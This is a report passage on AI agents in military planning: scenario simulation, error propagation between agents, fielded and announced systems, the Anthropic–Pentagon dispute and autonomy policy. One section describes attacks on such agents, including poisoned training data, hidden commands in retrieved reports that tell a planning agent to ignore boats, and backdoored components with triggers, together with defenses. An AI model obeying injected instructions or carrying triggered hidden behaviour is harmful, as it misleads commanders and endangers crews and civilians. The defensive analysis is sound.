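Someone has to describe the situation to the simulator before it can score anything. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) reports that a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up a scenario in AFSIM, a widely used American combat simulator, entering each side's forces and tactics, the terrain and much else. Scale says that this kind of modeling is often the first thing staffs drop in a crisis because it takes so long.

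GenWar, a tool from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, uses a language model to turn a plain-English scenario into inputs for the AFSIM simulator within minutes. AFSIM still calculates the physics and rejects physically impossible inputs. One of the laboratory's managers gives the example of a chatbot claiming to have landed 16 aircraft on the moon. But AFSIM has no basis for rejecting a false input that is physically possible, such as a fishing boat carrying four attack drones.

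To score option B, the simulator plays out the encounter many times. Each run draws different values for unknowns such as when the drones take off, whether the jamming works and whether the ships' guns hit. People supply the likely range for each, perhaps with an agent's help. If the ships escape damage in 800 of 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of success is 80 percent.

A much simplified model shows where such a number comes from. Let *j* be the probability that jamming stops the drones, and *g* the probability that the guns stop them if jamming fails. Then:

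P(success) = *j* + (1 − *j*) × *g*

If *j* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent. If the drones can switch frequencies, so that jamming actually works only 20 percent of the time, the result drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent.

Extra runs reduce the random error from about 2.5 percentage points in either direction with 1,000 runs to about 0.25 points with 100,000, but they don't reduce the 20-point error from the jamming assumption.

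Agents can help find such weak points. Scale AI describes agents that read the results and start more runs with changed variables. The planners will learn that option B depends heavily on jamming if the agents lower *j*, but not if they vary only the weather. Andrew Mara, who heads national security analysis at the Johns Hopkins laboratory, told Breaking Defense that the runs should show people which patterns and surprises need more thought, and that the goal "isn't to find 'the answer'". The laboratory also promises "traceable decision modeling" on its *GenWar Sim* page. That would be valuable in the strait if it let an officer trace the 80 percent back to the value of *j*.

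### The simulated enemy and the definition of success

The result also depends on how well the simulated enemy fights. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) tested the same friendly plans against two versions of the enemy in 50 invented scenarios, some of them about stopping ships at sea. The friendly side won 92 percent of the time when the enemy made one randomly drawn response, but 82 percent when the enemy drew eight responses and used the best.

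The ten-point drop does not predict what would happen in a war. Vidra and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Anote AI, used a simplified combat formula that nobody has validated, and basic random generators instead of language models. Even their stronger enemy only picked its response with the highest quality score, whereas a skilled opponent would look for a particular weakness in the friendly plan.

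Many older simulations use an enemy that follows a fixed script, which Huang and colleagues argue can turn a test of a plan into one-sided target shooting. In their system, the enemy predicts where the most valuable vehicles and weapons will go and moves its defenses to meet them. This enemy suppressed the plans 31.8 percent more than a rule-based opponent did. A language model could also play the enemy, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory has a second tool, SAGE, that lets chatbots play every side. James Miller, an assistant director there, acknowledged that SAGE "loves to go off the rails" when chatbots play every side.

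Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Vidra and colleagues score a plan's quality as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. A designer who cared more about risk would choose other weights, and sometimes a different plan would score highest. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, warns that a system optimized for enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat old mistakes of attrition warfare.

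In the strait, this choice decides which option comes first. Suppose the simulator gives options A, B and C success rates of 90, 80 and 70 percent if the boat is hostile, but there is a 30 percent chance that it is a fishing boat. If it is a fishing boat, the ships are safe under every option, but option A kills the fishing crew.

| Option | Ships safe if the boat is hostile | Ships safe overall | Ships safe and no fishermen killed |
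|---|---|---|---|
| A: fire on the boat | 90% | 93% | 63% |
| B: turn away, ready to jam | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| C: send a helicopter to check | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Under option A, the chance that the ships are safe is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1, or 93 percent. If success also requires sparing the fishermen, the second term drops out and the chance falls to 63 percent. That moves option A from first to last, although the boat and the weapons are the same. If jamming works only 20 percent of the time, option B drops to 72 percent in the last two columns. Option C, which does not rely on jamming, is then the best way to protect both the ships and the fishermen.

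### What a checking agent can catch

A checking agent looks for reasons a plan might fail. This is a central part of Thunderforge, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Several agents critique a war plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses the planners may have missed.

In the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024), American officers Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey note that planners under stress tend to fall back on their own way of fighting and lose sight of the enemy. They propose using agents to keep the plan focused on the enemy.

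It is less clear how much the criticism improves a plan. In another experiment by Vidra and colleagues, five agents each proposed a plan from a different specialty, such as intelligence or supply, and enemy agents responded to each plan. An adjudicator then chose the best two and added measures against the strongest objection to each. The final choice was a revised plan in 76 percent of scenarios. The friendly side still won 82 percent of the time, the same rate as with the original plans against the enemy with eight responses, and the revisions did not clearly reduce enemy pressure.

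In the strait, a good checking agent would flag that option B depends on jamming and that option A would be a disaster if the boat turned out to be harmless. It can flag the second problem only if its information shows that the boat's identity is uncertain.

### How later agents inherit an early mistake

Suppose the boat is harmless. The local fishing fleet bought new radios last month, and the detection agent's baseline predates them, so an ordinary radio triggers the alert. The camera could correct the mistake, but the warm shapes are generators, and the image model estimates a 70 percent chance that they are attack drones. The orchestrator then writes "fishing boat carrying four attack drones" in its summary for the planning agents, leaving out the 30 percent chance that this is wrong.

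Every later agent could now do its job perfectly. The planning agents draft sensible responses to a hostile boat, and the simulator starts every run with four drones on the deck. The checking agent finds a flaw in the helicopter's route but never questions the target, because it reads the same summary. The commander learns that option A has a 90 percent chance of success and that several agents have reviewed it. Their agreement adds almost no evidence about the boat, because they all relied on one radio alert and one set of images.

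Vidra and colleagues found a similar fault in their own software. A setting meant to change how the program framed each scenario was only a label, so when they tested whether framing affected the plans, they measured an effect of exactly zero. Someone could have mistaken that result for robust planning. They caught the mistake because their system recorded the settings, the plans and the scores separately. In the strait, a display could likewise show "identity uncertain" beside the boat while the planning agents never received those words.

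Liikola and Blomvall argue that, in planning generally, militaries that use AI mainly to reduce and simplify data may return to a mechanical picture of war that fails when events change. To avoid this in the strait, each agent would have to pass on the 70 percent figure and its source along with the claim. The simulator would have to run both possible identifications of the boat. The checking agent would need the original images and radio recordings, and an instruction to check whether the identification is right.

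### From a decision to orders, and back to planning

The commander chooses option B. Agents draft a new course for each ship, instructions for the jamming operators and a list of frequencies to leave clear so the ships can still communicate. In the Belfer Center article, Farnell and Coffey expect agents to save hundreds of hours in every planning cycle by writing and sending orders.

Letting agents send orders is much riskier than letting them draft orders. Someone can fix a bad draft in a few minutes, but a bad order may reach five ships, and some captains will have acted on it before a correction arrives. An officer should therefore approve an order before it leaves the headquarters, at least when it moves ships or permits the use of weapons. The agents would still save most of the writing time.

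As the ships turn, the surveillance drone gets closer and its camera shows nets, generators and people sorting fish. The estimated probability that the boat is hostile falls from 70 percent to 5 percent. The planning agents recalculate and suggest that the ships return to their original course. Scale calls plans that change this way "living documents". Liikola and Blomvall also want planning to continue throughout an operation, and they would let agents help make tactical adjustments during combat "provided sufficient authorization".

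They do not establish what is sufficient. The commander approved option B when the boat was probably hostile, and it is unclear whether permission to jam should still apply once the boat is probably not hostile. One solution would be to attach the main assumption to each approval. If the assumption failed, the permission would lapse and the commander would have to decide again. Crews will also struggle to follow a course that changes every five minutes, so an agent should probably need evidence of a substantial improvement before it proposes a change.

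### How an opponent could attack the sequence

An opponent could try to cause such errors. Scale AI lists several kinds of attack and several safeguards without pairing them, but most can be paired fairly easily.

Poisoned data could train a detection agent to treat a real threat as normal. The proposed safeguard is to record where important data came from and who has handled it. This should help against someone who alters files, but it would help much less against an opponent who stages misleading events, because the sensors would record those events accurately.

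Language models receive instructions and information as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so instructions hidden in a document can mislead them. For example, a planning agent might retrieve a report containing a hidden command to ignore certain boats. Scale's safeguards include restricting each agent's permissions and requiring a person to approve particular actions. Preventing a planning agent from sending orders stops it from sending false ones, but it can still recommend a bad option that a hurried commander might approve.

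A compromised component, such as a model or tool with hidden behavior, may work normally until a particular event triggers it, so routine tests can easily miss the problem. Scale therefore recommends aggressive red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, followed by testing throughout its life and monitoring for unusual behavior. The monitoring software should not contain the same component, or the attack may disable both the system and its monitor.

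Physical decoys fool the sensors themselves. Cross-cueing offers some protection, because an object that looks real in infrared may look wrong on radar. But an opponent can also exploit cross-cueing by using a decoy to draw the best camera away from the real threat. In its doctrine brief, Scale AI asks for exercises that include deception, jamming, false signals and poisoned data.

An agent's explanation of its own reasoning is weak protection against any of these attacks. Scale lists "chain-of-thought reasoning", in which a model writes out its steps, among the features that make its alerting system a trusted partner. But Scale warns later in the same paper that a convincing rationale can hide manipulation or error. A commander deciding whether to fire on the boat would learn more from the original images than from the agent's account of them.

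If officers suspect an attack, they must be able to continue with fewer agents or none. The doctrine brief proposes simpler tools that run locally, along with clear fallback modes, for places where communications are poor. In the strait, jamming might cut the links to the surveillance drone and the planning software on shore. The detection agents on the ships would keep running, but the staff would have to compare the three options by hand, which they would do badly without practice.

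## What have armed forces built, tested and used?

The US military uses AI agents every day for office work and has begun to bring them into planning and targeting. There is much less public evidence that agents have run any part of a real battle. Companies can describe a contract, a staged demonstration and a working product in much the same words, so it can be hard to tell which one an announcement is about.

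The table sorts the main cases into four grades. An announced system has a contract or a launch statement. A demonstrated system has worked at least once, in conditions its maker chose. A system is under test when military users try it in trials or exercises, and in operational use when a unit or headquarters uses it for real work, even if the work is routine.

| System and maker | User | Function | Delegated authority | Grade and date | Who vouches for it |
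|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge: Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft | Pacific and European Commands | Drafts plans and tests them in simulations | Run analyses; people choose the plan | Under test; contract March 2025 | The Pentagon for the contract, the maker for progress since |
| Agent Network: Palantir and Lumbra | Pacific, Southern and European Commands | Scans intelligence and offers options, including targets | Search and recommend, but not select or strike targets | Announced June 2026 | The Pentagon |
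| Agent Designer on GenAI.mil: Google | Pentagon staff and service members | Lets them build agents for reports, memos and data analysis | Multi-step tasks in unclassified work | Operational use since March 2026 | The Pentagon and the maker |
| Army agents: a Pentagon task force | 101st Airborne Division and others | Shorten cyber and reporting tasks | Not public | Operational use, 2026 | The officer who leads the task force |
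| Danti's intelligence agents | Special Operations Command | Compare images, sensor data and news | Search and draft reports | Under test; exercise in 2026 | The maker |
| Fury: Scout AI | None named for the demonstration | Directs a vehicle and drones | Carry out an approved plan, including the strike | Demonstrated, early 2026 | The maker and press reports |
| Claude: Anthropic | US forces in the Iran war | Supported operations | Not public | Operational use, 2026; agentic use unconfirmed | News reports |

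### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, announced the prototype contract for Thunderforge on March 5, 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI supplies the agents, Microsoft the language models, and Anduril its Lattice software, which combines data from drones and other sensors. The first users were Indo-Pacific Command, since renamed Pacific Command, and European Command. According to Defense One, they wanted help developing campaigns, dividing resources across a theater and assessing strategy. The government did not disclose the price.

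Ten months later, in January 2026, Scale executives Tadross and Jonker still described part of the product in the future tense. They wrote that planning agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight.

In October, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed Breaking Defense's stronger claim that the technology is now deployed at both commands and that an unnamed research organization had found planning teams worked faster with it. The same item promotes an eBook by Scale AI, so the claim may well come from the seller. "Deployed" could also mean only that a headquarters has installed a prototype and tried it in exercises, without using it to write a plan that its forces would have to follow. It is safer to grade the technology as "under test" until one of the commands describes such a plan.

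### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Thunderforge was a single prototype for two commands, but on January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth made agents a priority for the whole department. His memorandum, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), orders seven "pace-setting projects". Each requires one accountable leader, monthly reports and a first demonstration with a real user within six months.

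Two of the projects concern agents directly. Enterprise Agents covers office work, and Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike. Among the other projects, GenAI.mil gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial AI models, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting, Open Arsenal turns technical intelligence into weapons, and Project Grant deals with deterrence.

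The memorandum prioritizes speed throughout. Officials must field new AI models within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any non-statutory requirement, and officials must remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend.

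The 30-day rule conflicts with careful testing. If a command spends two months testing an agent, the model inside it may be out of date before the test ends, and the results may not hold for the replacement. The department could repeat a fixed set of tests on every new model, but that also takes time and staff.

A strategy is evidence of what leaders want. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted the new strategy as the Pentagon's third for AI acceleration in four years.

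### Agent Network and targets "within seconds"

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on June 25, 2026, about two weeks before the six-month deadline. According to the Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The suppliers are Palantir, whose software underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company that makes orchestration software.

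The first uses of the US Department of Defense's agent network are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department eventually wants units to draw agents from one shared network instead of each building its own. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

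According to the official release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This limit is much tighter than in the January strategy, which had agents helping all the way to the execution of a strike. It still leaves the agents a good deal of influence. If they find forty possible targets and show the commander five, the commander may never learn what the other thirty-five were.

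The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale". But the release describes testing as a future step and doesn't mention any exercise or operation in which a commander has used the network. The project therefore counts as announced, despite the word "launched".

### A hundred thousand office agents

Agents are much more common in routine work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first AI model. In March 2026 it added Agent Designer, which lets people without programming skills build an agent by describing it in ordinary language. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, says the tool is for unclassified work. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives examples such as writing after-action reports, turning images into memos, and analyzing financial data. Staff can share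 an agent with their team, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports that some agents come ready-made.

By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them in more than 1.1 million sessions, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026). A session is one person using one agent once.

Those totals average only about 11 sessions per agent, and since a popular agent can account for thousands, many others must have hardly been used. The official also put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week. But 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks is more than 220,000 a week, so if both figures are right, use had already fallen below its average since launch.

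It is also unclear how many of the 103,000 are agents in the sense used here. In its announcement, the Pentagon calls them "custom AI assistants" that can perform multi-step tasks, but a saved prompt that always produces the same kind of memo would not qualify.

Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a Pentagon task force that sits with soldiers and builds tools for them on GenAI.mil, Maven Smart System and another data platform. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, he says that an agent built with the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another, for officials preparing security for the soccer World Cup, cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The figures come from the head of the team that built the agents, and they measure time saved but not mistakes. They are still better evidence of use than a download total,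 because each concerns a specific job that people already had to do.

Unclassified work can be harmful. At the same conference, Garrett Lee, who sells security software for Broadcom, described a hypothetical AI system that can read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is a list of the force's weak points, which no single document contained. Lee has a commercial interest in raising this problem, but it is real for any agent that combines sources.

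### Scout AI's exploding truck

Of the systems in the table, Fury, which coordinates military robots, was delegated the widest authority, in a demonstration by its maker, the American start-up Scout AI. TechSpot, quoting an interview with Wired, described a test in which Fury directed a self-driving off-road vehicle and several drones to destroy an unarmed truck.

An operator gave Fury a short written command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) made a plan and divided it among smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on the vehicle and the drones. Each smaller model acted as a separate agent and passed instructions to the software that steers or flies the machine. Within minutes, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones. One drone then flew at the truck and set off an explosive charge on impact.

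TechSpot reports that the strike happened "without real-time human intervention", while Scout AI's press release describes a commander who approves the plan before Fury carries it out. Both accounts can be true, because a person was in the loop for the plan and at most on the loop for the explosion. Scout also says that Fury adjusts its plan as the situation changes, which makes it harder to tell what the commander has approved. If the truck drives off and parks beside a bus, for example, it is unclear whether the approval covers a strike there.

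The demonstration shows that a language model can turn a sentence into a coordinated attack by real machines, but it provides little evidence of how often this would work. A system that failed half the time could still produce one good video, and the truck did not try to hide, drive away or jam the drones. Scout AI says it used real hardware and no scripted control, but a buyer would also want to see the results of many runs, including failures.

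### Exercises and other armed forces

Danti, a company in Atlanta, sells agents that search satellite images, sensor data and news reports at the same time, compare them and mark what is uncertain. A cell from US Special Operations Command used them in Trojan Footprint 26, an exercise in Europe, after requests for information began to pile up. In ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform*, the company says that its software kept information moving to NATO allies and that nearly all American combatant commands now use the platform. Both claims come from Danti, but an exercise with a real backlog is a fairer test than a sales demonstration.

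Most of the evidence from other countries concerns systems that can speed up a strike without having to plan their own steps toward a goal. NATO bought its own version of Maven Smart System in 2025. The British Army tried out Asgard, a network that links sensors, software and weapons, in Estonia the same year. Israel's military has acknowledged using Gospel, a program that recommends targets, in Gaza. Ukraine uses partly autonomous weapons, such as drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. Scale AI's claims about a Chinese "command brain" are not based on a test or a fielded system.

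### Language models in the Iran war

The best evidence from combat comes from the American war with Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" and says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. One of the tools was Claude, Anthropic's language model. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war even after talks with the company had broken down.

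"Support" is a vague term, but in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) lists what Claude did before the dispute, including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, published by Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Neither source establishes which of these tasks Claude did during the war with Iran.

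Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool used in the Iran war had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). It was one of several machine-learning tools that his airmen already had and adapted under pressure. At Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, technical experts working beside operators prototyped dozens of apps during the war, some of them AI bots (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

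Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, gathers intelligence and sensor data on one display and helps staffs identify and process targets. It is a decision-support system, and adding a language model does not make it agentic.

An AI system counts as an agent if the software, rather than its user, chooses the steps. Analysts who put one question at a time to a model are using a chatbot. If they ask which launchers moved overnight, and the software picks the databases, requests new images and returns a ranked list, they are using an agent, even if a general still approves every strike.

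The military's assurance that humans made the final decisions could be true in both cases. The public evidence is enough to call the Iran campaign AI-assisted, with at least one language model involved, but calling it agentic would require records of what the software did between receiving a question and answering it. Hetrick's team now builds tools on Maven, so the platform may well host agents today, but that doesn't show it did so during the war.

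### Who decides what a military model may do?

By the time of the Iran war, the Pentagon was already trying to remove Claude from its systems. It had used the model in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The January strategy told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, but Anthropic's terms excluded two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

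Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later court opinion. Amodei refused on February 26. Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, Fortune (2026) reported.

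Amodei considers mass domestic surveillance wrong even where it is legal, because the government can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly practical. He accepts that they "may prove critical" to defense one day but argues that today's models are too unreliable to run them. He says the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. He also says that, as far as the company knows, neither exclusion had ever held up the military's use of Claude.

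The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in AI weapons "that operate without human involvement". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out much more than these two uses, including battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to many defense contractors. His claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account, in which the military already used Claude for operational planning.

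If Parnell and Amodei both meant what they said, they disagreed more about who can rule out certain uses than about the uses themselves. An "any lawful use" clause leaves the limits to law and Pentagon policy, and a later administration can change that policy. A contractual exclusion remains in force until the supplier agrees to drop it. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and commanders should make such decisions, and that a company should not be able to interrupt an operation.

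That last worry is more serious with agents than with chatbots. An officer whose chatbot refuses a question can ask someone else. If one agent in a chain refuses at step thirty of fifty, the later steps may stall, and people may not notice for some time. But the refusal could also be the only thing that stops a bad order from going further.

### The courts split

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some were given six months to phase it out. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts.

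In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, finding that the designation under one law was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record of evidence the government submitted as "slim."

Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the results differ because the California court read its law as requiring a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have. The Washington majority found no such requirement in the Act, so a reasonable fear that Claude might fail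 in an operation was enough. The dissenting judge thought the Act did require malice.

The government had some evidence for that fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had warned that a possible operation would breach its terms. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

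On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a filing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards, and that no AI company could keep a safeguard if the Pentagon could apply the same label to companies whose safeguards it disliked. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

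A supplier's terms can therefore limit what a military does with AI, but only while the military needs that supplier. Pentagon staff told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives, which gave Anthropic some leverage. Meanwhile, the department signed agreements with other leading AI companies. Dawn's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* reports that the department presented these agreements as a way to avoid depending on one vendor. If only one company prohibits a use, the military may turn to another company's model for it.

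On November 20, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon still used Claude. "Not for sort of war activities," he answered, nor for the things Anthropic refuses to do. Anthropic had tried to bar two uses of its model, but if Michael is right, the military has stopped using it for all other war work too.

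## How does agentic warfare differ from earlier kinds of military autonomy?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model in fully autonomous weapons, but some weapons of that kind are decades older than language models. The Phalanx gun on American warships has been able to find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself since 1980. Unlike Phalanx, an agentic planning system works out its own steps and can take on many kinds of job, and it may never fire anything. American policy on military autonomy deals mainly with weapons that select and attack targets, so it covers Phalanx much more clearly than it covers planning agents.

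### Four functions that a machine can take over

The word "autonomous" can describe very different machines. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automation, distinguished four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These roughly match the four stages of Boyd's OODA loop. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

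The three researchers used a ten-level scale for decisions. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 3, it narrows the options to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores people.

A camera that turns toward any movement automates information gathering, and a program that estimates whether the moving object is a tank automates analysis. If the program also recommends which of six tanks to attack first, it automates part of the decision. A missile that steers itself to the chosen tank automates the action. A company could advertise any of these as autonomous, even though they perform different tasks.

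In its automatic mode, Phalanx performs all four functions, but only for one task. Agent Network works only on the first three and, according to the Pentagon, leaves the final choice of targets to people. It therefore has much less authority over weapons than Phalanx, a gun from 1980, although it does a far wider range of work.

### Five older categories

The table compares agentic systems with five older kinds of automation. It describes typical cases, and real systems often combine several of them.

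| Category | Who breaks the goal into steps? | Functions automated | How open is the task? | How long does it run? | Tools it can reach | Where can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated defenses (Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot) | Engineers in advance; crews set the rules | Up to all four | Very narrow: stop incoming missiles and aircraft | On watch for long periods; seconds or minutes per attack | Its own radars and weapons, and linked ones | Before switching it on, or during an attack if there is time |
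| Loitering munitions and other autonomous weapons | Engineers; planners choose the area | Up to all four | Narrow: find and hit certain targets | Minutes to hours | Its own sensors, steering and warhead | Before launch; afterwards only over a working link |
| Drone swarms | People set the mission; software divides it among the drones | Mostly gathering and action, with some decisions | Narrow: search or attack an area | Minutes to hours | The drones' sensors and weapons | Before launch, or by recalling the swarm |
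| Decision-support systems (Maven, Delta) | The user | Gathering and analysis, with some ranking | Moderate: set functions on varied data | Continuously, with short tasks | Connected databases and sensor feeds | Before anyone acts on the output |
| Earlier planning software | Engineers define the possible steps; some programs arrange them | Mostly analysis and decisions | Narrow: one modeled field | Minutes to hours per plan | Fixed data and models | Before anyone issues the plan |
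| Agentic systems | The agents, as they work | Any of the four, depending on permissions | Broad | Minutes to days or longer | Any tool its permissions allow | At approval points, or by cutting off its access |

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, links radars, computers and missiles. The crew sets rules in advance for which aircraft or missiles count as threats, and in its most automatic setting the system fires at anything that matches unless someone stops it. Patriot does similar work on land. Air defense has therefore long kept people "on the loop", which Scale AI presents as a shift that modern war demands. Unlike an agentic system, however, Aegis cannot plan an operation such as an evacuation.

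A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. One example, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), is the Israeli Harpy, which since the early 1990s has been able to find and destroy enemy radars without help. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose and attack targets without contact with an operator.

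Specialists disagree about what to call such weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes the V2U as fully autonomous but also claims that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". Both statements can be true only if end-to-end autonomy requires more than choosing a target and hitting it. For Bondar and Mande, the drone must also take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS and decide how to strike. By that standard, full autonomy in a single drone starts to resemble agency.

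A weapon's autonomy depends as much on the army's choices as on the engineering. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to complete a mission while an operator supervises. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, which puts the person "in the loop" rather than "on the loop" as a supervisor. A change of settings could move the same drone from one category to the other. An agent's permissions can also change its category, and they are as hard for outsiders to see as the drone's settings.

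Of the earlier kinds of military autonomy, swarms look most like systems of several agents, because their members divide up a job. Most swarms divide it by fairly simple rules, such as sending the nearest free drone. CSIS reports that a single first-person-view drone often needs three to six people to hit a target, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander, so the pressure to automate more is strong. A language model could direct a swarm, as Fury did with its vehicle and drones.

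Decision-support systems developed in response to this labor problem. Delta, Ukraine's battle-management software, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Its developers added applications one at a time as soldiers asked for them, and users decide which one to open. An agent working on top of Delta could make that choice for them, which would make the platform partly agentic without any new sensor or weapon.

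The oldest system in this comparison is SAGE, an American air-defense network that began operating in 1958 (unrelated to the Johns Hopkins wargaming tool of the same name). Its computers combined radar reports, calculated where fighters could meet a bomber, and could send steering commands to some of the fighters. Operators still identified the aircraft and assigned the weapons. Expert systems, which spread in the 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners used DART, a program that scheduled the transport of troops and equipment, to produce plans in hours instead of weeks. Proponents of agentic warfare promise similar time savings today.

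### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". The definition includes operator-supervised systems, in which a person can step in and stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator could select a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not all tanks of a given model.

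Every weapon in these categories must leave its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, so that the level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting. The judgment can concern when, where, how and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that this phrase did not appear anywhere in Pentagon policy. The revision did not add it to the directive.

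Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its operators intend, that its design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon needs a new review if later changes to its algorithms, missions or targets take it outside its earlier approval.

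Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
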